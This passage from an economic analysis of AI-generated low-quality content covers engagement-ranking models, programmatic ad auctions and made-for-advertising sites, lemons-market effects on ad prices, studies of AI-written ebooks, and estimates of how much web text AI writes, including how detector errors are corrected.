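Slop isn't the only thing that engagement ranking rewards. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, study creators who can win views either by making something better or by adding tricks such as a misleading thumbnail or an enraging first line. In their model each creator makes one post, choosing its quality q and its level of tricks g. In the main example,

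engagement = q + g

cost to the creator = q + γg

value to the viewer = α + q − g/t

Here γ, which is below 1, is the cost of a trick relative to quality, α is the value of a plain post made without effort, and t is the viewer's tolerance for tricks. The platform shows the post with the highest engagement, excluding any with negative value to the viewer, and that post's creator receives a prize of 1.

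Tricks are the cheaper way to raise engagement, so creators use as many as viewers will tolerate. To add more without losing viewers, they also have to raise quality. Tricks and quality therefore rise together, as when a carefully made video has a lurid thumbnail. Immorlica and colleagues checked this against survey answers from 1,730 Twitter users and found that angrier tweets had more likes, though the correlation was weak (0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed). They used likes as a measure of quality, but likes are also a form of engagement, so the result may only confirm that anger attracts reactions.

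In the model, making tricks more expensive also lowers the quality of what people watch. In an example with two creators, t = 1 and α = 0, each unit of tricks needs one unit of quality to offset it. When tricks are free, creators spend everything on quality, and the average quality of posts watched is 0.67. If tricks cost half as much as quality (γ = 0.5), a third of the spending goes on tricks and average quality falls to 0.44. Immorlica and colleagues infer that platforms could improve quality by publishing how they rank posts, because creators would then waste less effort working out the ranking rules.

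If a plain post is worth 1 to viewers, a platform that picked posts at random would give them that 1, because creators would have no reason to add tricks or quality. When the platform ranks by engagement instead, competing creators add tricks until a post is barely worth watching, and its value to viewers falls to zero. This result holds only if all viewers have the same tolerance for tricks. When tolerances differ, engagement ranking sometimes does better than random choice. But if they differ widely enough, ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality, because each creator aims at a small group and the reward is too small to justify much effort.

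The model seems to imply that generative tools should improve what people watch by making tricks cheaper, but this depends on two assumptions that don't hold for slop. The first is that viewers know what a post is worth before they watch it, whereas a feed starts playing a clip before the viewer has judged it. The second is that each creator makes only one post. An account that makes 900 videos a month can make another video instead of making up for its tricks with quality.

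### What the platform gains and risks

Ads between videos earn money regardless of who made the videos. YouTube pays creators 45% of the Creator Pool and keeps the other 55%, whatever people watch. If generated videos get a tenth of the eligible views, their makers get a tenth of the creators' money, which leaves less for other creators. YouTube pays nothing for Shorts made by people outside the programme, and either spends the revenue from them on music licensing or keeps it. So an account that posts constantly but never qualifies for the programme still gives YouTube places to put ads.

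Chen and colleagues explain why a platform might knowingly show people things that aren't worth their time. In their model, the platform rewards creators with extra exposure, an "attention subsidy". This encourages them to work harder, and the better videos attract more attention that the platform can sell. Under a mild condition, the most profitable plan rewards most creators with exposure alone and pays cash only to the most able. But this depends on creators responding to an audience by improving their work. Someone who makes 30 videos a day with the same tools is likely to respond by making 60, in which case the platform has tried its viewers' patience and got more videos instead of better ones.

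Some platform policies encourage volume. Tang and Wikström quote TikTok's advice to share fresh content continuously and not to worry about a big production budget. In October 2026 YouTube began testing a monthly bonus, which increases with views, for creators who upload Shorts on a consistent schedule, according to Net Influencer's *YouTube Pilots Monthly Shorts Bonus Program Tied To Upload Consistency And Views* (2026). The test is invitation-only and covers six countries. YouTube has also built Google's Veo 3 video generator into Shorts, and more than a million channels used its AI tools in December 2025, according to Maxwell School's *Thorson Weighs In on How People Feel About AI ‘Slop’* (2026).

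Platforms also have reasons to worry. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people talk about AI slop, notes that YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, called managing slop a priority for 2026. Pinterest has added filters for generated images, and TikTok announced a setting that reduces AI content in a user's feed. The setting can work only on videos that TikTok recognises as AI-generated, and Stanusch and colleagues found that 55% of the AI posts they studied carried no label.

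Viewers who get little from a feed may eventually leave it, but rival feeds also rank by engagement and carry many of the same videos. Advertisers could react sooner. Kapwing reports that YouTube worries about companies feeling devalued when their ads run beside slop. From February 2027, YouTube will pay creators directly, instead of through the pool, for Shorts ads that an advertiser aims at five or fewer specific channels. A channel that advertisers trust could then earn more than its share of views would bring from the pool.

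## How advertisers come to pay for junk pages, and what that does to ad prices

On the open web (websites outside the big platforms), advertisers usually choose an audience and a price, and software selects the pages where their ads appear. An advertiser who picks five YouTube channels, by contrast, knows where its ads will appear.

### One auction, step by step

Suppose a reader clicks on a slideshow called "15 Kitchen Mistakes Everyone Makes". Four things happen while the page loads:

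1. Code on the page notifies one or more supply-side platforms, which sell ad space for publishers, that there is a slot to fill. The notice gives the site's web address, the size of the slot and some facts about the reader, such as location and type of phone.
2. The supply-side platforms pass the notice to demand-side platforms, which bid for advertisers.
3. Each demand-side platform compares the notice with its advertisers' instructions. A frying-pan company might want people who recently shopped for cookware, at up to $4 per thousand impressions, on any site it hasn't blocked.
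4. The highest bidder wins, and its ad appears.

Nobody at the frying-pan company has seen the slideshow. Its staff gave the software instructions about readers and prices, and the software identifies the page mainly by its address. Stanford HAI's *Digital advertisers often fund misinformation unwittingly* notes that in older media, human buyers vetted a newspaper or television programme before placing ads in it. An address is a poor substitute for that vetting, because a junk site can have a respectable name. ANA's *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023), an audit by the advertisers' trade body, gives the example of Herald Weekly, an AI-generated site made to carry ads, which sounds as respectable as The Herald Tribune.

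The company's contracts make it hard to check afterwards where its ads ran. ANA found that each contract generally covers only the next company in the chain. The advertiser has a contract with its agency, the agency with the demand-side platform, and so on to the publisher, so the advertiser often has no right to see anyone's terms but its agency's. Supply-side platforms also buy space from one another, and each resale can defeat the filters that an advertiser has set. Of the 67 companies that wanted to take part in the audit, 46 couldn't obtain the records of their own ads because of legal and other obstacles.

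Even visiting a junk site may not show an advertiser how many ads it runs. Jounce Media, a firm that studies the supply of ad space, found that many junk sites remove their ads when someone types in the address, but fill the page with them when a visitor arrives from social media, a search engine or a box of recommended links.

### Buying visits and reselling them

The slideshow probably belongs to a made-for-advertising (MFA) site, which profits by paying for visitors and showing each one many ads. ANA found that MFA publishers often have little or no audience of their own, and that buying traffic is their main cost.

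In an example with invented figures, the operator pays 4 cents for each visitor who clicks on a recommended link. The visitor goes through eight slides with five ads on each, which makes 40 impressions. At a CPM (price per thousand impressions) of $2.25, advertisers pay 9 cents for them. The operator receives 70% of that, or 6.3 cents, and makes a profit of 2.3 cents. An ordinary article with three ads would earn less than half a cent from the same visitor. At these prices, buying visits is profitable only if the operator shows each visitor at least 26 ads.

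A million such visits cost advertisers $90,000. Of that, the intermediaries take $27,000, the sellers of traffic $40,000 and the operator $23,000. Reputable publishers are among the sellers of traffic because they often run boxes of recommended links below their articles.

The cost of writing matters little here. If the operator spreads the million visits over 200 slideshows at $15 each, the writing costs $3,000, less than a tenth of the cost of the traffic. Generating the slideshows at five cents each would raise the operator's profit from $20,000 to nearly $23,000. The saving helps more when advertisers block the site, because the operator can fill a new one for $10 instead of $3,000.

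### What the 2023 audit found

ANA's audit followed $123 million that 21 advertisers spent between September 2022 and January 2023, which bought 35.5 billion impressions. The auditors compared the addresses where the ads ran with a list of 4,500 known MFA sites from DeepSee, a research firm, and found the ads on about 2,200 of them. In the part of the data they checked this way, MFA sites received 21% of impressions and 15% of spending.

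One company spent 0.13% of its ad money on made-for-advertising (MFA) sites, and another spent 42%. The average campaign ran on 44,000 websites, far too many for anyone to inspect, although 3,000 sites supplied 86% of all impressions. Chatbots can't have written most of the junk, since ChatGPT appeared only in late November 2022 and MFA sites were already full of dated and recycled articles.

Advertisers bought space on MFA sites partly because it looked cheap. ANA reports that CPMs there were 25% lower than elsewhere, though its figures for MFA sites' share of spending and impressions imply a gap of about a third. The ads were also highly viewable, and few of the visitors were bots, so software told to find cheap, viewable impressions seen by humans will favour MFA pages. But Jounce found that ads on these pages were at least 50% less likely than average to get credit for a sale. An advertiser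 who pays 25% less for ads that are half as likely to get that credit pays 50% more per credited sale.

Ad buyers had little reason to look further. The investigations firm Kroll, which interviewed 35 people for the audit, heard that agencies' performance payments often depend on how much they save the client. Many clients also knew little about the problem. In an ANA survey in autumn 2023, only 8% of companies said they had tracked their MFA spending before the audit's first results came out that June, and a quarter still hadn't heard of MFA sites.

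ANA applied the 15% to a global market of $67.3 billion and concluded that about $10 billion a year went to MFA sites. That estimate is too precise for an audit of 21 volunteer companies whose exposure ranged from almost nothing to 42%, but the audit did show that companies with large budgets could spend heavily on these sites without noticing.

### MFA spending since the audit

Publicity about the audit prompted companies to sell services that block MFA sites, and GroupM, a large media-buying group, announced new protections. ANA began publishing a regular benchmark from advertisers' transaction logs, and the share of spending going to MFA sites fell sharply. According to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*, the median was 2.3% in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.8% in the second, though some advertisers still spent up to 28.7%. ANA (2025) reported a record low of 0.39% for the third quarter. The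 share then rose to 1.1% in the first quarter of 2026, and ANA (2026) identified AI slop as an emerging type of MFA that advertisers need to guard against.

Some of the fall since 2023 comes from changes in what ANA measured. The 15% was a share of spending on websites, while the benchmark also covers mobile apps and connected TV (television delivered over the internet). Websites made up 42% of the benchmark's spending in early 2026. If all the MFA spending was on websites, it was about 2.6% of web spending, not 1.1%. ANA has also revised its series, and now gives 0.4% to 0.6% for all of 2025. The companies in the benchmark share their logs voluntarily and probably watch their spending more closely than most. Still, these differences probably don't explain the whole drop from 15%.

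Spending on made-for-advertising (MFA) sites no longer separates careful advertisers from careless ones. In early 2026, the half of advertisers that got more for their money spent 1.1% on MFA sites, and the other half spent 0.8%. The weaker half lost far more to ads that nobody could measure (21.4% of spending) or that readers had little chance to see (16%).

### Measuring AI slop in the auctions

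The Trustworthy Accountability Group, an industry body set up to fight ad fraud, released the first careful estimate of how much programmatic ad spending reaches AI slop (TAG, 2026). It worked with ANA and the data company Fiducia, and used two methods. DeepSee classified whole sites across $34 million of spending and put slop's share at 2.4%. Another firm, Mobian, evaluated individual pages across $14.8 million of spending, and people checked the pages it flagged. This method put the share at 1.3%, with a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points.

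TAG counted content as slop only if it was mass-produced to make money, mostly by AI, with little human input or value to readers. An edited article that AI helped to write didn't count. The 11,552 slop sites covered parenting, recipes, personal finance and how-to subjects, much as content farms did 15 years ago, and also published made-up viral stories. Many were near-identical copies of one another.

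On the usual measures, the slop looked better than the rest:

| | AI slop | Other pages |
|---|---|---|
| Viewable impressions | 77.2% | 74.9% |
| Invalid traffic, such as bots | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| Quality-adjusted CPM | $7.08 | $6.15 |

The quality-adjusted CPM is the price of a thousand impressions that were measurable, viewable and free of fraud. Advertisers paid 15% more for these on slop sites. The advertising industry built its tests to catch hidden ads and bots, so a generated recipe page with a real visitor and a large ad at the top passes them.

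Existing MFA lists would catch much of this material, since 88% of the slop was also MFA, but current tools miss the other 12%. Exposure again varied widely, from 0.11% of one advertiser's spending to 13.84% of another's.

These shares are much smaller than the volume of slop on offer would suggest. *AI Slop and Peril for the Open Web* (Marschall, 2026) reports that DeepSee counted 143.5 billion low-quality, AI-generated impressions entering the auctions in January 2025 alone. That is more than three times the number of impressions the benchmark's advertisers bought from all sites in the five months around it. Most of those AI-generated impressions may have gone unsold, or been bought by advertisers who don't share their logs.

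### Companies that fund misinformation

The same auctions send ad money to sites that publish falsehoods. *Companies inadvertently fund online misinformation despite consumer backlash* (2024), a Nature study by Wajeeha Ahmad and colleagues, found that advertising largely finances online misinformation. According to NewsGuard's *Stanford researchers find that 67% of advertisers unknowingly place ads on misinformation* (2024), the study covered nine million ads from 42,000 advertisers. In the top industries, 46% to 80% of brands regularly advertised on misinformation sites. NewsGuard, which sells its ratings to advertisers, supplied data for the study.

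*The Role of Advertisers and Platforms in Monetizing Misinformation*, an earlier version of this work by Ahmad, Sen and colleagues, reports that most of the company decision-makers surveyed didn't know their ads ran on misinformation sites and strongly preferred to avoid them. Those who were unaware or unsure became more supportive of a platform-based remedy after learning that ad platforms amplify the problem.

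In a separate survey experiment, the researchers told consumers that a company's ads had helped to fund misinformation, and demand for its products fell by 13%. If only one customer in a thousand finds out and reacts the same way, the company loses about 0.013% of its sales. Public anger therefore gives companies little reason to check where their ads run until a journalist or campaigner names them. Ahmad and colleagues propose that ad platforms provide the information instead. This would be cheap, but the platforms would lose their cut of any spending that advertisers withdrew.

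Blocking made-for-advertising (MFA) sites wouldn't solve this problem, because a site that spreads false medical claims may have loyal readers and only a few ads on each page.

### Extra pages and extra impressions

A flood of pages doesn't lower ad prices, because advertisers buy impressions, not pages. Suppose readers open a million pages a month with three ads on each, and advertisers pay $9,000 for the 3 million impressions, a CPM of $3. If ten times as many articles share these visits, each earns a tenth as much, as in the free-entry formula. But as long as people spend the same time reading, the number of impressions and the CPM stay the same. Publishers first notice the flood as a drop in views.

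The CPM falls if impressions grow faster than advertisers' budgets. That could happen if people read more, or if each visit produces more ads, which is how MFA sites make their money. Suppose a tenth of the million visits go to slideshows with 40 ads each, raising the total to 6.7 million impressions. If advertisers still spend $9,000 and treat every impression alike, the CPM drops to $1.34, and ordinary publishers lose 60% of their income after losing 10% of their visits. The real fall would be smaller, because lower prices attract more advertisers and some buyers avoid MFA sites.

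If MFA sites show 40 ads a visit and other sites show three, MFA sites need only about 3% of visits to supply 30% of impressions. This helps explain how they could grow, by Jounce's estimate, from about 5% of web auctions in early 2020 to nearly 30% by mid-2023.

### One price for good and bad pages

Junk can also lower prices without adding any impressions, if buyers can't tell it from the rest. Suppose a thousand impressions are worth $4 to an advertiser on a real page and 40 cents on a junk page. An advertiser who can't tell them apart will bid no more than the average. If 15% of the pages are junk, that is

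0.85 × $4 + 0.15 × $0.40 = $3.46

and if half are junk, it is $2.20. The good publisher receives less than its space is worth, and the junk publisher receives far more.

Economists call this a market for lemons, after George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of used cars. Good sellers can leave, which makes the average worse for those who stay. To see how far this can go, suppose 85 real publishers each offer a thousand impressions, and the CPM each needs to stay in business varies evenly from $1 to $4.

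- **With 15 junk publishers**, the first bid is $3.46. Publishers who need more than that leave, so the share of junk rises and the bid drops a little more. The process settles at about $3.33, with 66 real publishers left.
- **With 85 junk publishers**, the first bid is $2.20, and only 34 real publishers can live on that. Junk is now 71% of the total, so the bid falls to $1.43, which leaves 12. The next bid is 85 cents, and the last real publishers leave.

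A moderate amount of junk therefore reduces good publishers' income, while a large amount can destroy the market. Falling ad prices would hurt some junk publishers too. The slideshow operator who pays 4 cents a visit breaks even at a CPM of $1.43 and would have to find cheaper traffic if prices fell below that. A site with free visits from search or feeds could keep operating.

Two of ANA's findings from 2023 fit this account. The auditors found no discernible correlation between the price of ad space and the share of its impressions that were viewable and free of bots. MFA space also sold at a discount of only 25%, although Jounce's sales figures suggest that the discount should have been at least 50%, so buyers recognised only part of the difference. TAG's slop prices are harder to reconcile with the lemons model. Uninformed buyers should pay the same for slop as for other pages, but the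 benchmark's advertisers paid more, probably because their software bids higher for viewable ads.

The model also suggests that junk has little effect on current prices. If 2.4% of impressions are slop, the average bid in the example falls from $4 to $3.91. An advertiser with the highest exposure in TAG's data, nearly 14%, would bid about $3.50.

### What prices did in 2025 and 2026

Marschall argues that the spread of low-quality sites is pushing CPMs down, but gives no prices. The average CPMs in ANA's benchmark don't show a steady fall:

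| Quarter | Open auctions | Private deals | All programmatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $2.75 | $5.83 | $3.74 |
| Q2 2025 | $4.41 | $7.15 | $5.81 |
| Q3 2025 | $3.55 | $9.88 | $6.86 |
| Q4 2025 | $4.29 | $8.49 | $5.55 |
| Q1 2026 | $3.58 | $7.77 | $4.42 |

Anyone can bid in an open auction, but only invited advertisers can buy through a private deal. Over the year, the price per thousand impressions (CPM) rose 30% in open auctions and 33% in private deals. Private space cost about 2.1 times as much as open space at the start and 2.2 times as much at the end. The gap should have widened more if buyers had been losing confidence in the open web.

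This is weak evidence, because the number of advertisers supplying data rose from 23 to 66 over the period, and the newcomers may buy different things. The first quarter of 2025 also includes November and December, when holiday campaigns usually raise prices. An average for all websites could also hide a fall at particular publishers. But a collapse like the one in the second example would probably show up even in data this rough.

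CPM doesn't measure how many impressions a publisher sells, so a newspaper can lose income while its CPM rises. Total ad spending doesn't show whether publishers are earning more either. Rijo's *Amazon starts selling ads inside ChatGPT to its own advertisers* (2026) reports that the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body, has raised its forecast for growth in American ad spending in 2026 to 12.3%. Much of that money may bypass independent websites. According to McKinsey's *The agentic advertising economy*, spending may continue to move away from the open web. For example, Amazon now lets advertisers who buy through its demand-side platform place ads inside ChatGPT.

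The lemons problem gives advertisers one reason to prefer a large platform. On the open web, a junk site lowers what advertisers will bid for everyone's space and bears almost none of the loss. A platform that sells all its own space bears the whole loss, so it has more reason to keep junk out. Anderson and de Palma's mailbox owner was in a similar position. But the platform loses money only if advertisers notice the junk, and they rely heavily on the platform's own reports. TAG describes social media as the main and fastest-growing place for AI slop. One vendor told it that 25% to 40% of social video space was "misaligned", but the term is vague and the vendor's business is checking ad quality.

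### Lists, private deals and curated marketplaces

The simplest defence is an exclusion list of sites where an advertiser refuses to appear. Cheap pages make this defence much weaker, because an operator can replace a blocked site faster than anyone can find the new one. Integral Ad Science, which sells ad-checking services, found that the exclusion lists on leading demand-side platforms were missing over 90% of known AI-generated sites, according to PPC Land.

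An inclusion list instead limits ads to the sites it names. In 2017 the bank JPMorgan Chase cut the number of sites carrying its ads from 400,000 a month to between 5,000 and 10,000, and its results didn't get worse. General Motors found in 2018 that its ads had run on more than 800,000 web properties, and tested lists of 15,000 and 4,000 with no harm to performance. The excluded sites therefore can't have been contributing much to either company's results.

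Inclusion lists work less well for small publishers. In the earlier example of 85 real publishers and 15 junk ones, suppose 60 of the real ones get onto advertisers' lists. Buyers now know what they are getting from those 60 and will pay up to $4. The other 25 share a pool with the 15 junk publishers, where the average bid drops from $3.46 to $2.65. New and specialist sites are the most likely to be in that pool. TAG found effectively no slop at known publishers, but even on unknown sites only one impression in 27 was slop. An advertiser who avoids all unknown sites therefore rejects about 26 acceptable impressions for each one of slop. ANA suggests keeping about 5% of spending in open auctions to test new sites, which gives newcomers some chance of getting onto the lists.

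Private deals cost more, and in 2023 many didn't deliver what advertisers thought they were paying for. The last column of the table below divides the CPM by the share of impressions that weren't on MFA sites.

| Type of purchase in ANA's audit | CPM | Impressions on MFA sites | Cost per thousand other impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private deal, 1 to 10 sites | $6.03 | 0.02% | $6.03 |
| Private deal, 11 to 500 sites | $8.49 | 1.3% | $8.60 |
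| Private deal, over 500 sites | $5.52 | 19.8% | $6.88 |
| Open auction | $2.75 | 26.8% | $3.76 |

The deals with more than 500 sites were mostly packages that a supply-side platform or agency had put together, which the trade calls curated marketplaces. They cost twice as much as open auctions and had nearly as much junk. Tom Triscari, an adviser to the audit, compared them to the bundles of good and bad mortgages that banks sold before the 2008 financial crisis.

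The last column also shows why a rational advertiser might put up with junk. In open auctions, an advertiser could throw away a quarter of its impressions and still pay less for each remaining one than in any private deal. The comparison is inexact because private deals include television and special ad formats, which cost more wherever they are bought. But a ban on MFA sites raises an advertiser's average CPM, so an agency whose payment depends on a low CPM has a reason to resist it.

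Private deals accounted for nearly 88% of programmatic spending in the second quarter of 2025, according to ANA (2025), and about 61% in early 2026, after many more advertisers had joined the benchmark. MFA spending was low in both periods, so which sites a deal includes probably matters more than whether it is private.

ANA claimed in early 2026 that buying better ad space lowers costs, because the more efficient half of advertisers paid a CPM (cost per thousand impressions) of $5.45 and the other half paid $7.40. But in Fiducia's figures for the second quarter, the more efficient half paid more ($7.90 against $6.55), although it still paid less per thousand impressions that passed the quality tests ($11.94 against $13.80). ANA sorts advertisers into the two halves by how much of their money reaches impressions that pass those tests, so the more efficient half is bound to look good on that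 measure. Kimberly-Clark, the maker of Kleenex, provides better evidence because it tracked its own spending over time. It cut the cost of a good impression by 31.4% after it began monitoring individual impressions.

Sellers can also screen sites. In 2023 ANA found that 71% of the spending on one supply-side platform went to MFA sites, while eight other platforms had almost none, which suggests that their standards for accepting publishers differed widely. Raptive and Mediavine, which sell ads for independent websites, now refuse AI slop, according to PPC Land. Raptive has rejected thousands of creators. It has also published a survey of 3,000 Americans in which suspicion that an article was AI-made cut readers' trust by nearly half and their interest in buying products advertised beside it by 14%. Raptive profits if advertisers believe this, but it would also lose advertisers if its own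 sites filled with slop.

### When the advertisements are cheap too

Generative tools also cut the cost of making ads, which could raise ad prices by bringing in more bidders. A bakery with $100 to spend on impressions at $3 per thousand can buy about 33,000. If a designer charges $500 for the ad, the bakery's total cost is $600, or $18 per thousand impressions. If a generative tool makes the ad for almost nothing, the total stays at about $3 per thousand. Many small businesses that couldn't justify paying $18 could justify paying $3.

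How much this raises the CPM depends on what the newcomers are willing to pay. Suppose five advertisers bid for a slot, each valuing a thousand impressions at anywhere from $0 to $6, with every amount equally likely. If the winner pays what the runner-up would have paid, the average price is $4. Five more bidders of the same kind raise it to $4.91. But if the newcomers are small firms that value a thousand impressions at no more than $3, the average price rises only to $4.06, because they are rarely the runner-up.

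Small new advertisers could raise prices more for slots that attract few bids, many of which are on junk pages. A bakery owner has no staff to maintain an inclusion list and no transaction logs to check for such pages. Ads that are cheap to make could therefore increase the income from junk pages, even if they do little to the price of space in a good newspaper.

Three-quarters of the advertisers McKinsey surveyed expected AI to raise total media spending, and a third expected it to improve the return on their ads by at least 10%. These respondents had already invested in the tools, and their forecasts don't separate the effect of cheaper ads from that of better targeting. The open-auction CPM rose 30% over the year to early 2026, which would be expected if more bidders had arrived, but the change in ANA's group of advertisers could also have caused the rise.

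AI tools are also taking over more of the buying, and Rijo reports that they now direct 12% of ad spending. If they are told to find the cheapest viewable impressions, they will choose junk pages as earlier bidding software did, but faster. To avoid this, an advertiser would have to give them a goal that junk pages can't easily meet, such as sales that wouldn't have happened without the ad.

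## Average, viewed and best quality: what the measurements show

An ad can pass every viewability test even if the article beside it wasn't worth opening, so counts of sites and impressions can't show whether cheap production has made information worse. That depends on the average quality of what is published, viewed quality (the average weighted by views), and the quality of the best items.

### More attempts, more hits

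Cheaper production could raise the quality of the best work. Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel argued this in a 2018 study of recorded music, after digital technology had cut the cost of bringing a song to market. Their argument depends on the fact that nobody can reliably predict which songs people will like. If one song in 100 turns out well and nobody knows which in advance, 1,000 releases yield about 10 good songs and 2,000 yield about 20, along with about 1,980 failures. If record companies could predict success, they would already be releasing all the good songs, and lower costs would add only songs they had been right to reject.

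The argument works best if the extra attempts are about as good as the earlier ones. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, test whether this holds for books written with generative tools. Their model has three ingredients: the number of books, their average quality and the spread of quality around that average, which follows a bell curve. Quality here means whatever makes people buy a book. The benefit to readers beyond what they pay, which economists call consumer surplus, is proportional to

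ln(1 + sum of e^quality)

where the sum runs over all the books on sale.

If the number of books doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 and nothing else changes, average quality stays the same. The 200th-best book is now as good as the 100th-best used to be, and the new 100th-best is better than the old one. If average quality falls and the number stays at 1,000, books are worse at every rank. Generative tools may do both at once. Reimers and Waldfogel illustrate this case with five times as many books and an average that is lower by half a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Starting from 1,000 books, those assumptions give roughly these results:

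| | 1,000 books, average quality 0 | 5,000 books, average quality −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best book | 3.24 | 3.18 |
| 10th-best | 2.34 | 2.39 |
| 100th-best | 1.28 | 1.56 |

The 100th-best book improves a good deal, the 10th-best barely improves and the best gets slightly worse. Extra attempts raise quality less near the top, while the fall in the average lowers quality equally at every rank. Readers who want a decent book therefore benefit more than readers who want the best one.

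By the formula, readers' surplus rises by about 15% in this example. But e^quality is always above zero, so every additional book raises the total, however bad it is. The formula assumes that searching takes readers no effort and that bad books never hide good ones the way junk hides good messages in Anderson and de Palma's mailbox. Conversable Economist makes the condition explicit in discussing the study, saying that a wider choice of middling books is a modest gain if readers can easily ignore the bad ones.

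### Ten million ebooks

Reimers and Waldfogel counted the English-language ebooks that Amazon listed each month from 2020 to 2025, about 10 million in all. Monthly releases rose from about 100,000 before mid-2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. Travel releases grew ninefold between the busiest months of 2022 and 2025, while releases on education and teaching didn't grow.

The economists then drew a random sample of 331,360 titles. They measured each book's usage by its number of ratings, which follows sales closely, and adjusted for how long the book had been available. They also ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 of the books through a detector from Pangram Labs. The detector found almost no AI text in books from before 2023 and some in more than half of those released in 2025. The detected share is close to what it would be if AI accounted for all the growth in releases since 2022.

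AI books attracted 61% fewer ratings than other books released in the same month and category, had worse sales ranks, and were rated about 0.2 stars lower on a five-star scale. Average usage therefore fell, but the number of moderately used books rose, much as the model predicts. In categories where releases grew fastest, books ranked below the top 200 in a month attracted more readers than books at the same ranks had before. Readership within the top 200 did not measurably change.

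Most of the gap between AI books and other books comes from who uses AI. More than 40% of the 2023–2025 books by newcomers contained AI text, compared with about 10% of those by authors who had published before 2023. Among the established authors, the less successful ones were more likely to use AI. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, only 35% to 40% of the gap remained. It also shrank each year, apparently because the tools improved and not because authors got better at using them, since those who had already published several AI books didn't do significantly better with the next one.

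In the May 2026 revision, Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised consumer surplus by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. The 2025 figure ranges from 3.2% to 9.8% depending on how readily readers substitute one book for another. The abstract of a later revision, now titled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), describes the gain as modest and gives no figure. An earlier version, summarised in NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), used a different comparison. It found that surplus would have fallen by 13% if the same number of books had appeared at the new, lower quality, but that the increase from 3.6 million to 6.7 million books turned this loss into a gain of about 5%. Under either method, readers gain only because there are so many more books.

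*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses sales figures and the full text of 14,419 novels, nearly all self-published, in genres such as romance and fantasy. It classes a book as substantially AI-written if a detector attributed more than a quarter of the text to AI. Such books made up 20% of the titles but 12% of early sales, and 10% of the top 5% by sales. Their share of sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026, and the highest-earning one sold 80,431 copies. Each of these books is less likely to sell well, but enough are published that some do.

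### Why books are an imperfect guide

Ebook authors earn money only when someone buys their book, and buyers can read a preview and reviews first. The owner of an ad-funded page earns money even from readers who regret opening it. A purchase is also reasonable evidence that the buyer expected to enjoy the book, whereas a page view may show only that a search engine ranked the page first.

Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's flat-fee reading subscription, comes closer to the free web, because a subscriber pays nothing extra to open another book. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the sales lead of books without AI text over substantially AI-written books was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres where more titles were available through the subscription. Genres differ in other ways, so the subscription may not be the cause. But the result suggests that cheaply produced books do better when readers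 aren't paying for each one. If so, the book studies probably understate how well cheaply produced pages do when reading is free.

Readers can also finish only a few novels a month, while they may open dozens of web pages a day. A bad choice of page matters less than a bad choice of novel, but readers have to choose pages far more often.

### How much of the web AI writes

The four most useful counts of AI text on the web all draw on Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that takes a snapshot of public web pages roughly every month. They give very different figures, mainly because they count different things:

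- **New articles.** Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers 55,400 English articles with known dates. AI wrote most of the text in about half of those published since early 2025, and the share has hardly moved since.
- **All English pages.** Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found clear signs of AI in 10% of pages captured in July 2026. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release the share was over a third, but only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date.
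- **All pages with enough text to judge.** Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that 24% contained text that AI had written or edited in August 2026. They used 5.1 million pages in many languages.
- **Whole sites.** He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, looked for sites consisting mostly of AI-written prose. These made up 2% of the sites first archived in late 2022 and 25% of those first archived in early 2025.

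AI's share of all pages must be lower than its share of new ones, because the web still holds so many pages that people wrote before 2022. It can also keep rising after the share of new pages levels off. If half of all new articles come from AI, each month's additions still move the overall share towards one half. This is probably why Visokay and colleagues find faster growth since 2025, at 8.1 percentage points a year, while Graphite finds a plateau.

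Differences in method could explain much of the gap between Pew Research Center's 10% and Visokay and colleagues' 24%. The two counts are only a month apart, and both use a free detector from Pangram. But Visokay and colleagues leave out pages with less than 500 characters of main text, which removes 42% of captures, and they correct for AI text that the detectors miss. Pew reports neither step. About 28% of the pages containing English in Visokay and colleagues' study also contain AI text. By a rough calculation, if all the short pages counted as human and the detector caught 72% of the AI pages, a raw count would give about 12%, much closer to Pew's figure.

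### How detectors err

One kind of detector measures how predictable a text is, on the theory that a language model tends to choose likely words. Another learns from labelled examples of human and AI writing. Both sometimes flag human writing as AI (false positives) and miss AI writing (false negatives).

Even a low rate of false positives matters when AI writing is rare. He and Govindan give an example in which 5% of sites are AI-written and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 sites, it would flag all 500 AI sites and 95 others, so about one flag in six would be wrong. They cut the false positive rate to 0.12% by checking 15 pages on each site. One of the remaining mistakes was a site that hosts the Bible, which appears many times in language models' training data and is therefore very predictable to them.

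Researchers can correct a total if they know how often the detector errs:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 20% of pages, wrongly flags 5% of human pages and catches 72% of AI pages. The true share of AI pages is then 15/67, or about 22%. If newer chatbots' writing reduces the detection rate to 45% and the detector still flags 20% of pages, the true share is about 38%.

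Visokay and colleagues apply this correction with separate error rates for different languages and kinds of site. They estimated false positives from pages captured before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text. Pangram's free detector had a false positive rate of 1% on the texts used to calibrate it, but among the pre-2022 pages it flagged 4.5% of the English-only ones and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. Site templates apparently triggered it more than the writing did. It caught only 36% of the non-English AI text in a benchmark.

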